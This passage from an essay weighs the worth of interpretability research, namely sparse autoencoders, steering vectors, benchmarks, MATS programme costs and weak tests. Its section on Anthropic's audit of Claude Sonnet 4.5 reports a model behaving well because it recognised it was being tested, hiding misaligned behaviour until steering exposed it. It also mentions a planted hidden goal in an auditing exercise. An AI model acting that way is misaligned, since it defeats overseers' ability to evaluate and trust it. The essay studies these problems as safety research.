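| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a single direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

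*AxBench* is usually cited against SAEs, but it is also evidence against steering vectors. At steering, prompting scored almost four times as high as difference in means, the averaging method that Panickssery and colleagues used for contrastive activation addition. Prompting also improved from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while difference in means stayed at about 0.24 on both. Difference in means was excellent as a detector. The SAEs came close to it only when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, and even then the SAEs did only about as well as a classifier that counts words.

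The steering scores are not conclusive. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this explains some of the SAEs' poor performance. Their own ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the activations, and its much higher score suggests that the usual methods choose poor directions. More fundamentally, developers train chat models to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic on request is one of the easiest instructions to follow. The benchmark doesn't cover cases where a prompt would fail or would reveal the researcher's aim to the model.

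In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to the part about SAEs. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. With the new labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA and matched it on several of the sites. Prompting was still better overall, though the gap had mostly closed on the grade for including the concept.

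This shows that bad labels had hidden much of what SAE features can do, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of features and labels, whereas a developer usually starts with a behaviour to control and may find no good feature for it. They also compared the score on their chosen concepts with LoRA's score on a different set. They think steering with features is "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it more suitable for research than for products.

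### Looking for something unknown

In all of these tests, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect or produce it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong job for an SAE. An SAE's copy of an activation can't contain more information than the original, so a probe trained on the original starts with an advantage. But someone has to choose a concept before training a probe, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without that input, and a researcher can search the list for something nobody had thought of.

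Their main example is a study Movva led on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. An estimate of V needs this kind of comparison with alternatives, although Movva is arguing for his own method.

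Peng and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic that used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the second line did end in "rabbit". Experiments that changed these features supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that the word would matter.

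An unreliable feature also does less harm in this kind of work. A feature that misses a third of the headlines about protest is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protest matters. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and stop using the SAE. Peng and colleagues accept that someone who cares mostly about controlling known behaviours has no reason to be persuaded by their argument.

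Discovery matters for safety if a model might have a goal its developer doesn't know about. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the things SAEs have been useful for. Smith and colleagues had already cited the exercise as an example of the kind of work that still excited them.

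An exercise like this is a much better test than copying accuracy because the organisers know the right answer. It is also closer to a real safety problem than predicting clicks. To estimate V from it, we would also need to compare auditors who have SAEs with equally skilled auditors who have every other tool. The SAE saved a week if the second group finds the goal a week later, and it may have been essential if that group never finds it. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, since the organisers have to choose something their model can learn cleanly.

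### How reliably steering works

The early papers on steering mostly reported averages, which can look good even if steering fails on many inputs. Suppose that adding a vector has an effect of +3 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The average effect is +1, so steering appears to work, even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on half of the inputs.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected individual inputs. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that showed the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and recorded how the difference changed as they varied the strength of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5. They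 then fitted a straight line to these results and used its slope to measure how steerable the question was. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the questions did. Some behaviours hardly responded.

Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the desired answer was "A" or "B", so the vector should not have been biased towards either letter. Steering was still easier towards one of them, and which one depended on the behaviour. Careful researchers already knew to balance shared differences between prompts. This problem is harder because the bias appeared even in balanced data.

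The vectors carried over to new prompts reasonably well, though usually with some loss. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for safety, since people mainly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do. The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, so some behaviours may be hard to capture with one direction.

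It would help to know in advance which behaviours those are. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* used fairly small models and multiple-choice answers, but later work has not solved the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still treats predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aspiration.

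Researchers have made steering vectors easier to produce and found other uses for them. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, represent character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user only has to describe a trait in words. An automatic procedure then collects the activations and computes the vector with the same arithmetic as contrastive activation addition. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident. A developer can also use the vector to monitor whether the trait is appearing, without changing the model. Monitoring may be the more reliable use, since difference in means did well as a detector in *AxBench* but poorly at steering.

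Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five traits in a standard personality model, and found they could combine them with simple arithmetic. Work on both methods has continued in 2026. MATS lists an April paper by Pierre Beckmann on persona vectors, and the position paper by Peng and colleagues appeared in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

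### A test that steering repaired

The strongest evidence that steering is useful for safety comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it behaved well to pass, so Anthropic could no longer tell from the tests how it would behave elsewhere.

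Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for the model's recognition that it is being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's ability to evaluate its model had broken, and interpretability researchers partly repaired it.

Prompting is not an obvious substitute here, because telling a model that it is not being tested may well make it more suspicious. More realistic test scenarios might work, but it is very difficult to write ones that fool a capable model for long. Unreliable steering is also less of a problem in an audit than in a product. If a vector fails on half of the inputs in a product, half of the users get the wrong behaviour. In an audit, the same vector still exposes some of the misbehaviour on the other half, which is enough to show the auditors that the 0%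 result was wrong.

The result depends on what the vector did. Subtracting a vector from a model's activations can damage the model in other ways, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty of such work is verifying that an effect comes from removing the model's recognition of tests.

The best vector in this audit came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a method Turner's group published in 2023. SAEs did not beat it, despite years of research by many people, partly in the hope that SAEs would supply cleaner directions than crude subtraction can. For the hits-based case, this means the method with less research behind it has the clearer success in safety.

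### The change of direction at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main goal. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its example. The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and trying something more complicated only when those fail.

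The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, hoping that they might translate any activation into something people could read. In the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, it felt that it had learned little about whether this was possible. Researchers had designed SAEs that copied activations more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate a copy had to be or how much a given improvement mattered. The team thinks it would have made much faster progress if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks from the beginning.

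This is close to the test of usefulness that Shlegeris asked for in the December 2023 debate. What happened over the next two years is some evidence that he was right about how to judge SAEs. It doesn't show that he would have been right to stop people from trying them, since nobody could have run the 2025 tests without good SAEs.

According to Wiblin's summary of Nanda's 2025 interview, Nanda thinks interpretability that picks up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided that developers combine it with other safeguards. An imperfect SAE might contribute to this aim, which is much less demanding than the earlier one of complete understanding.

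Some readers of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that their value is almost impossible to foresee. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world. This argument applies the second premise of the hits-based case, that nobody can pick the hits in advance, to all of science. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical improvements.

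The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Google DeepMind still allows projects that begin with curiosity, but wants researchers to set a time limit, then look for a task that would show whether they have found anything, and move on if they can't think of one. The team aims for two weeks in its own projects, though it says the ideal time will vary for others. Two weeks is also the length of the research sprint in Nanda's MATS stream. Under this rule, a funder could keep funding many short, speculative projects and would only have to add a test at the end of each.

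### What the two methods might be worth

None of these studies measures V in researcher-weeks, so any figure needs invented inputs, though the evidence limits which inputs are reasonable. For research use, a simple estimate is the number of people who use a method, times the weeks it saves each of them per year compared with the best alternative, times the number of years it stays useful.

SAEs save almost no time in detecting or controlling a known concept, because a linear probe or a prompt usually works better and takes fewer resources. Their value has to come from discovery. If simpler methods match SAEs at discovery in general, as they did at finding flaws in datasets, V is about zero even before subtracting the time spent on follow-up work. At the other extreme, suppose SAEs save 300 interpretability researchers eight weeks a year for five years, which is 12,000 weeks. If Peng and colleagues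 are also right about the promise of SAEs in the social and health sciences, and 1,000 people there save two weeks a year over the same period, the total rises by 10,000 weeks to 22,000. A much higher total would require SAEs to find something important that no other method could, such as a dangerous goal in a model that a company was about to release.

The low estimate for steering is similar. If it saves 100 researchers one week a year for three years, V is 300 weeks. *AxBench* and the work on reliability make it hard to justify a large figure from everyday control of models, where prompting works better. Audits are more promising. If developers run 20 audits a year and steering saves 50 weeks of work on each, V is 5,000 weeks over five years.

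The high estimate of steering's value depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose that releasing a badly misaligned model would do damage equivalent to ten million researcher-weeks, or about $50 billion at $5,000 a week. If steering lowered the chance of that by half a percentage point, it would be worth 50,000 weeks, more than all the time it could plausibly save. If it lowered the chance by a hundredth of a point, it would be worth 1,000. Some reduction is plausible because the Sonnet 4.5 audit corrected a false result of 0% on a real model before release. The size of the reduction depends on whether Anthropic could have found the problem another way, and on what it would do differently after learning that the rate was 8%.

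## What else the researchers could have done

A method can be very useful and still not have been worth developing, if the people who developed it could have done something better. The value of that alternative is the opportunity cost (*a* in the test). For a newcomer project, it consists of the newcomer's time, the mentor's time and the money.

Newcomer projects can be cheap to run, since experiments on GPT-2 Small need little computing power and hackathon teams work unpaid. But a newcomer can still spend ten weeks on a project, and a mentor hours supervising it, that they could have spent on other work.

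### The price of a place

In 2024, MATS told donors that a place on its programme cost about $35,000, excluding staff time. Extra places were cheaper. Donations paid for another 8.5 scholars in the winter of 2023–24 at $22,400 each, and MATS expected extra places that summer to cost $24,400. In a later appeal for summer 2025, Kidd, of MATS, again put the cost of a place at $35,000.

Grant records show only part of what the programme cost. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support for its work on the winter 2023–24 programme. Other organisations also worked on it, so dividing that sum by the number of scholars wouldn't give the cost of a place. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* lists $245,000 for the programme in April 2023, paid through a different organisation. For the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, Open Philanthropy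 recommended two grants totalling $3,382,029.

Staff time adds to this. MATS had eight full-time employees and ran two programmes a year. With 60 scholars in each, that is about three and a half weeks of staff time per scholar.

Mentors' time is harder to value. After the winter programme, MATS asked its mentors what they would give up to take on one more scholar. Of these mentors, 95% would have taken at least some of the time from their own projects, and 20% would have taken some from their other scholars. The mentors that winter included Sharkey, Turner and Zou, who had each led early work on one of the two famous methods. If successes come mostly from a few strong researchers, those researchers' time may be the most valuable resource a programme uses.

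Mentors also benefited. One thought the winter programme had put them three to six months ahead in their development as a mentor, and considered this more important than the research their scholars produced. But far fewer mentors than expected found that the programme had advanced their own research agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks.

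The survey also makes it possible to estimate the full cost of one extra place that winter. Scholars reported spending an average of 3 hours a week with their mentors, or 30 hours over ten weeks. MATS also employed research managers to keep projects on track. It asked scholars and mentors how many productive hours these managers had given them and how large a grant they would have accepted instead of having a manager. Among people who reported gaining hours, the answers imply that mentors valued their time at $690 an hour and scholars valued theirs at $160.

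| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's time | 400 hours at $160 | $64,000 |
| Mentor's time | 30 hours at $690 | $20,700 |
| Money, apart from the stipend | $22,400 − $12,000 | $10,400 |
| Total | | $95,100 |

The table assumes a 40-hour week and a price per place that includes the stipend of $30 an hour. It subtracts the stipend, which pays for the newcomer's time, to avoid counting that time twice.

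The $160 figure is probably too high, since scholars also valued the research managers for other things, such as emotional support. When MATS asked earlier alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come unpaid. Those answers may understate what the alumni gave up, because the programme also offered housing, food and a route into a career. At the actual stipend of $30 an hour, the newcomer's time costs $12,000 and the total falls to $43,100, nearly half of which is the mentor's time. Cash spending other than the stipend is 11% of the higher total and 24% of the lower one.

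At $5,000 per researcher-week, the two totals equal about 19 and 9 researcher-weeks. The invented example at the start assumed that an average project took ten more researcher-weeks than it gave back. That figure looks reasonable for a MATS project before counting its benefits, but much too high for a weekend hackathon.

Unsuccessful applicants also lose time. MATS had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and expected to accept 3–5% of them. If each had spent ten hours on the application, as Nanda's applicants did, the total would have been 12,200 hours for about 49 places, or about six working weeks per place. Some of them learned something from the task, so this time wasn't all wasted.

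### What the newcomers gave up

The amount of safety research lost depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. MATS found that 13% of scholars might have done alignment research with a mentor anyway and another 13% might have taken classes, besides those who might have worked on alignment independently or taken a technology job. The table gives invented figures for the safety research lost per ten weeks of a newcomer's time, in weeks of a competent safety researcher's work.

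| Alternative | Share of scholars | Cost to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% | 4 weeks |
| Alignment research without a mentor | 24% | 2 weeks |
| Classes | 13% | 1 week, through better work later |
| A technology job outside alignment | 21% | 0 weeks |

Valuing the newcomer's alternative job at zero is right only for a funder who cares about nothing but safety. An employer would have paid for that work, and the employer's customers lose whatever they would have gained from it. A funder who thinks the job would have helped bring dangerous AI closer might even count its loss as a benefit.

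The figure for people who would have had another mentor may be too high. When someone turns down a place elsewhere, the next person on the list can take it. One MATS mentor made a similar point, guessing that without their mentoring, two fewer people would have been in such fellowships, though perhaps not the two they mentored.

MATS could also have given the same scholar the same stipend and desk to work on a different part of AI safety. Choosing an interpretability project therefore meant giving up the whole value of the other safety project, and the hits-based case has to account for that loss. After the winter of 2023–24, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented. It planned to move towards evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI whose work is hard for people to check) and control (ways to prevent harm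 even from a model that is trying to cause it). By its own estimate, the whole AI safety field had about 500 technical researchers, so a programme with 60 scholars could change the field's balance through the mentors it chose.

In 2023, MATS argued that most of its scholars would have ended up working in AI or machine learning even if they hadn't joined, because most were already studying technical subjects at an advanced level. The later survey can't settle whether this is right, because it covered only one winter and the claim was about careers. If the claim is right, many scholars' participation took very little away from safety research, but it's still unclear how many would have gone into safety work without help.

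In the same post, MATS estimated that one more median safety scholar is worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. It gave two reasons: most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation", and safety has more easy problems left to solve. The second reason is plausible for a small field, but neither leads to a particular number, and MATS offered no data. Medians are also an odd choice for a programme that expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, and a few exceptional capabilities researchers might likewise do most of the harm.

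MATS didn't need such a high ratio for its own argument. Suppose one safety researcher does r times as much good as one capabilities researcher does harm, and a fraction f of the people whom the programme brings into AI go into capabilities. The good outweighs the harm if

**(1 − f) × r > f**

which means f must be below r / (r + 1). With r at 5, up to 83% could go into capabilities. With r at only 1, up to half could. The ratio is no help, however, in choosing between interpretability and control, because both choices produce safety researchers.

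### Too many people in one field

By 2023, at least one teacher of newcomers thought too many of them were choosing interpretability. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at that June's ARENA, an advanced training course in AI safety, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Places in the interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie worried that people who tried hard and failed were losing their motivation. He blamed himself for pointing too many students towards the subject.

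Segerie's deeper objection was that some other method would probably work better for most of what people hoped to do with interpretability. To catch a deceptive model, for example, he would rather read the reasoning it writes out than search its activations. He wanted more people to work on the technical side of AI regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities, attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and public outreach. He wrote that opportunity costs "can be huge", especially for researchers at large laboratories, but made an exception for people with a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. He was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on it.

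Segerie presented these alternatives without arguing for them at length. His figures are good evidence that beginners were crowding into one field, but they don't show that those beginners would have achieved more elsewhere, and a weekend's work on regulation might also have produced nothing.

His judgement of the two methods has held up fairly well. He was unconvinced by Anthropic's plan to overcome superposition with dictionary learning. He found the work on the maze-solving network promising, but doubted that steering vectors offered much more than prompting did. The later benchmarks mostly support his views on controlling models in ordinary use. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against his view of steering, because steering revealed bad behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

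Two years later, Nanda reached a similar conclusion about popularity. According to Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. He called it "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technical people find hard to leave alone. He also pointed to its better teaching materials and lower computing needs, which are the same advantages that let beginners start. Nanda had written much of that material himself, so he had good reason to welcome the field's popularity. If newcomers chose interpretability because it was attractive and easy to start, their numbers are weak evidence of its value.

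Nanda still thinks the field needs people, because AI safety as a whole has far too few resources for its importance and some people are much better suited to interpretability than to anything else. Interpretability can have too large a share of AI safety's resources and still need more people when the total is too small.

Another criticism is that newcomers can take the skills they learn in interpretability projects, such as writing and debugging machine learning code, to well-paid jobs making models more capable. AI companies may also favour interpretability research when hiring because they know how to judge it. One reader of MATS's report on its winter programme asked whether the programme would be most useful as "an upskilling program for the scaling labs", the companies building the largest models. Someone replied that although money and status might attract some scholars, scholars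 in general were strongly committed to reducing the risks from AI.

### The average project and the last one

Distinguishing the average project from the marginal one (the next one added) resolves much of this disagreement. In the earlier example, each project has an independent 1% chance of being a hit. If the field needs only one hit, its chance of success is 63% after 100 projects, 87% after 200, 95% after 300, 98% after 400 and 99% after 500. Each hundred projects adds about 20 percentage points on average, but the last hundred adds only about one.

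If each hundred projects costs as much as a five-point increase in that chance is worth, the effort as a whole looks like an excellent bargain, gaining 99 points for the cost of 25. But the fourth hundred adds only about three points, so a funder who could have seen this would have stopped at 300. If additional hits are also useful, the value of each further hundred declines more slowly, at a rate that depends on how soon the field runs out of good ideas and good people.

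The first papers on both successful methods had appeared by October 2023. A funder who stopped adding newcomers at the end of that year would still have had both hits, so those hits can't justify later projects. The later projects need another justification, such as the training they gave or the careful tests that lowered expectations for SAEs.

By the same reasoning, some of the criticism doesn't apply to the early projects. Nanda's 2025 remark was about a field of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that the first few dozen newcomers in 2022 had made a mistake. Segerie's criticism covers more of the period because he was writing in 2023, when the introductory courses were already crowded, but it still applies best to the next student choosing a project.

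Additional projects may also get worse supervision. Alumni told MATS that their least helpful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. A programme that grows faster than its supply of good mentors will have more of this poor supervision. But the supply was growing too. MATS received 78 applications from would-be mentors for the winter of 2024–25, which let it choose among them and gave it a chance to change the mix of subjects.

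### What the newcomers went on to do

Supporters can reply that the training was worth having even when the project failed. Some of it should be useful outside interpretability. MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24 rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the programme. MATS reported average gains of 1.53 points in technical skill, 1.93 in knowledge of the field and 1.35 in research taste, which means judging what to investigate and when to give up.

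Research taste should carry over to other topics. Some of the technical gain may not, since the example of it in the question was skill with TransformerLens. There was no comparison group, and most people improve at research after ten weeks of doing it. A few alumni thought they had lost something. One told MATS that they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said they would probably have spent more time learning to code.

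If the skills transfer easily, they also transfer to commercial work, so supporters who count easy transfer as a benefit have to count it as a risk too.

A stronger reply is that alumni started organisations. According to MATS, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, which would be about 45 people if the figure covers all 446 fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS. Tristan Hume, who donated to MATS, wrote on its fundraising page that Hobbhahn's interpretability research during the programme had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Returns from training may therefore be heavy-tailed too, with a few founders accounting for much of the total.

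But Hobbhahn credits MATS rather than interpretability. A scholar working on evaluations would have had the same office, visitors and potential co-founders. Apollo is good evidence for MATS, but it supports interpretability only if Hobbhahn wouldn't have joined MATS to work on something else, or wouldn't have founded Apollo after doing so.

The third reply is that nobody can simply move people's interest from one subject to another. Suppose an interpretability project is worth 4 researcher-weeks and a project in another area of safety is worth 6. If a funder turns 100 newcomers away from interpretability and 60 of them switch, the field gets 360 researcher-weeks of value instead of 400, because the other 40 have left. The policy adds value only if more than two thirds of the newcomers switch.

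Nobody seems to have measured that proportion, though some evidence suggests that people's interests can change. Segerie believed that he influenced his students' choices, and MATS reported that several scholars switched mentors during the programme when their research interests diverged. Courses also shape what their students find interesting. A teacher who adds good material on another subject may attract people to it without turning anyone away, which would avoid most of the loss in the example.

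The career data are encouraging but incomplete. Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's survey in the first half of 2024, 49% said they were working or interning in alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing independent alignment research. One person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7% for capabilities work, then removed two people from later programmes and two who replied after the survey period. Adding the two late replies back would raise the figure to 4.1%, though MATS objects that this would still leave out other late replies.

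These figures don't support the fear that the programme mainly supplied staff for capabilities teams. However, fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to. If no non-respondents were working in safety, the share of alumni working in safety would be about 36% rather than 78%. The true share is probably between the two. "Independent research" can also describe an insecure position. One alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

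In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but didn't explain how it had counted them. In MATS's analysis of its 2025 survey, the table shows between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the text below it gives 50–80% or more. None of these figures separates interpretability from the other research tracks or covers people who attended a hackathon, posted once on LessWrong and went back to their jobs.

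Even a perfect count of careers wouldn't measure the programme's effect. More than a third of the winter 2023–24 scholars might have done alignment research that winter without MATS. Some of them would be working in safety today anyway, so only part of the 78% should count towards t.

### When software can do the exploring

Automated research would make it cheaper to try many ideas, but it would not reduce all three parts of the cost equally. Suppose an AI agent could run a small interpretability project for $200 of computing, and an expert needed two hours to check the result. At $690 an hour, the check would cost $1,380, bringing the total to $1,580, compared with at least $43,100 for the extra place at MATS. Nearly 90% of the $1,580 would pay for the expert's time. Checking 500 projects would take 1,000 hours, about half a year of one expert's work.

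Some of this change already affects how newcomers are selected. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest, which cut the number going on to mentors from about 2,200 to about 600. Computing has also become a larger share of the cost. MATS now gives each fellow a $12,000 computing budget, close to the $15,000 stipend.

Cheap automated projects run by five hundred copies of one model might try much the same ideas. They would also train nobody, so t would be close to zero. A funder who wanted many small bets could buy them without newcomers, so the reason to pay for newcomers would be the researchers they might become.

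## What weak results cost other researchers

A failed research project may be worth less than zero if it leads to a weak or mistaken published result that other researchers spend time on. The simple version of the hits-based case assumes that failures are worth zero, as in Karnofsky's example, where the risky grant has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a failure costs only the money. If each failure also caused 100 deaths, the risky grant would prevent 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 410 deaths in expectation instead of 500, and the safe grant would be the better choice.

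The rarer hits are, the more losses each one has to make up for. With two hits among 500 projects, there are 249 failures per hit, so if each failure takes one week of other researchers' time, each hit has to make up for 249 researcher-weeks. Noise, the n in the test, can cause these losses when researchers read weak work, build on results that turn out to be wrong, or miss good work because there is so much else to look at.

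### Reading time

If newcomers publish 200 weak posts and 50 people spend half an hour on each, readers spend 5,000 hours in total, or about two and a half working years. Each post takes up 25 hours of readers' time, about 0.6 of a working week. This is small compared with the 9 to 19 researcher-weeks that an extra place at MATS requires. But two people at a weekend hackathon might spend only 32 hours between them on their project, so readers could lose nearly as much time as the project took.

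Fifty readers is probably too many. Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, so fifty readers would be equivalent to the whole profession reading every weak post. If five people read each post and the other 45 each take a minute to decide not to, the total falls to 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks.

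Forum posts get very uneven attention. On LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page, the interim report by Sharkey's group has 149 points from readers' votes and 23 comments, while a February 2025 post about matching features across layers has 9 points and no comments. This fits the reply that researchers lose little time to most weak work because they ignore it. But votes and comments are a poor measure of reading time. A July 2024 post on whether SAEs carry over from a base model to its chat version also has no comments, but it has 67 points, so plenty of people must have looked at it.

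### False leads

A mistaken result does more harm when somebody believes it. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims about what parts of a network do, and 10% of the claims are true. Their test passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so 80 of the 100 true claims pass, along with 180 of the 900 false ones. Only 80 of the 260 positive results, about 31%, are true, so anyone who picks one at random to build on will probably pick a mistake. If each of the 180 false results leads someone to waste four weeks, researchers lose 720 weeks in total, or about 0.7 weeks per claim tested.

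If a stricter test lets only 5% of false claims pass, the share of positive results that are true rises from 31% to 64%. Repeating the original test independently has the same effect, because 64 true claims and 36 false ones would pass both times. But if the second test has the same flaw as the first and passes the same claims, the share stays at 31%, however many people repeat the test.

Choosing better claims to test helps about as much. If 30% of the claims are true, 63% of the original test's positive results are correct. Newcomers may well choose worse claims than experienced researchers, since choosing them well is part of research taste.

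In a famous 2009 demonstration of a weak test, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had tested a very large number of points without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and recommends also running each analysis on a network with random weights. If an explanation looks just as good for the random network, it isn't evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

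One weak test in interpretability uses activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes as though a concept in the prompt had changed, the copied part seems to be where the model represents that concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (November 2023) that this inference can fail when the researcher copies only one direction in the activations.

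They built a tiny network to show how. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so its output equals its input. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed.

For an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first along a direction that gives equal weight to the first two numbers and none to the third. The runs differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch splits this difference between the first two numbers, adding 2 to each. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that the direction stores the input, but the patch changes the output only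 through the second number, a path that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. They used an existing optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. In a layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, patching along the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference. When they left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost very little of its effect in the same check, so they did not conclude that the method is useless. But a researcher who skipped the check could have reported both directions as discoveries.

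The Stanford group behind distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that patching along the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. They also showed that the check can reject a correct finding. In the tiny network, the third hidden number does carry the information, but it loses 80% of its effect when the check removes the part that supposedly doesn't matter. They still credited Makelov et al. with moving the field forward.

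One of them, Christopher Potts, later made a partial concession in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotated lyrics for a rap song about interpretability methods. He wrote that the structure in these examples is mathematically real but that it is hard to say whether it matters. If no possible input would make the model use a path, finding the path may reveal little about how the model works.

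The second weak test automatically scores SAE features using a language model's descriptions of them. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models. A high average score therefore can't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

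Part of the explanation is that a feature active on a single word is easy to describe, and a random network still receives different words as different inputs. Later-layer features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Those in the random copies did not, so a measure of abstractness could distinguish the two where the usual score fails. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that the score worked well on their one-layer model, so the test was probably more trustworthy in the first SAE papers than in later work on larger models.

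In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed important parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at probing and at editing the model's behaviour.

They also made the interim report's test on artificial data harder. With 32 features per dimension instead of two, some much more common than others, three of the four modern SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. Those three designs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which a researcher who didn't know the true features could easily have taken as a good result.

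The patching method came from Stanford and the automatic scoring from OpenAI, not from beginners, and experienced researchers relied on both. A weak test misses mistakes no matter who uses it. But an influx of newcomers increases the number of claims, and many of them will have learned the same tests from the same tutorials.

### Crowding

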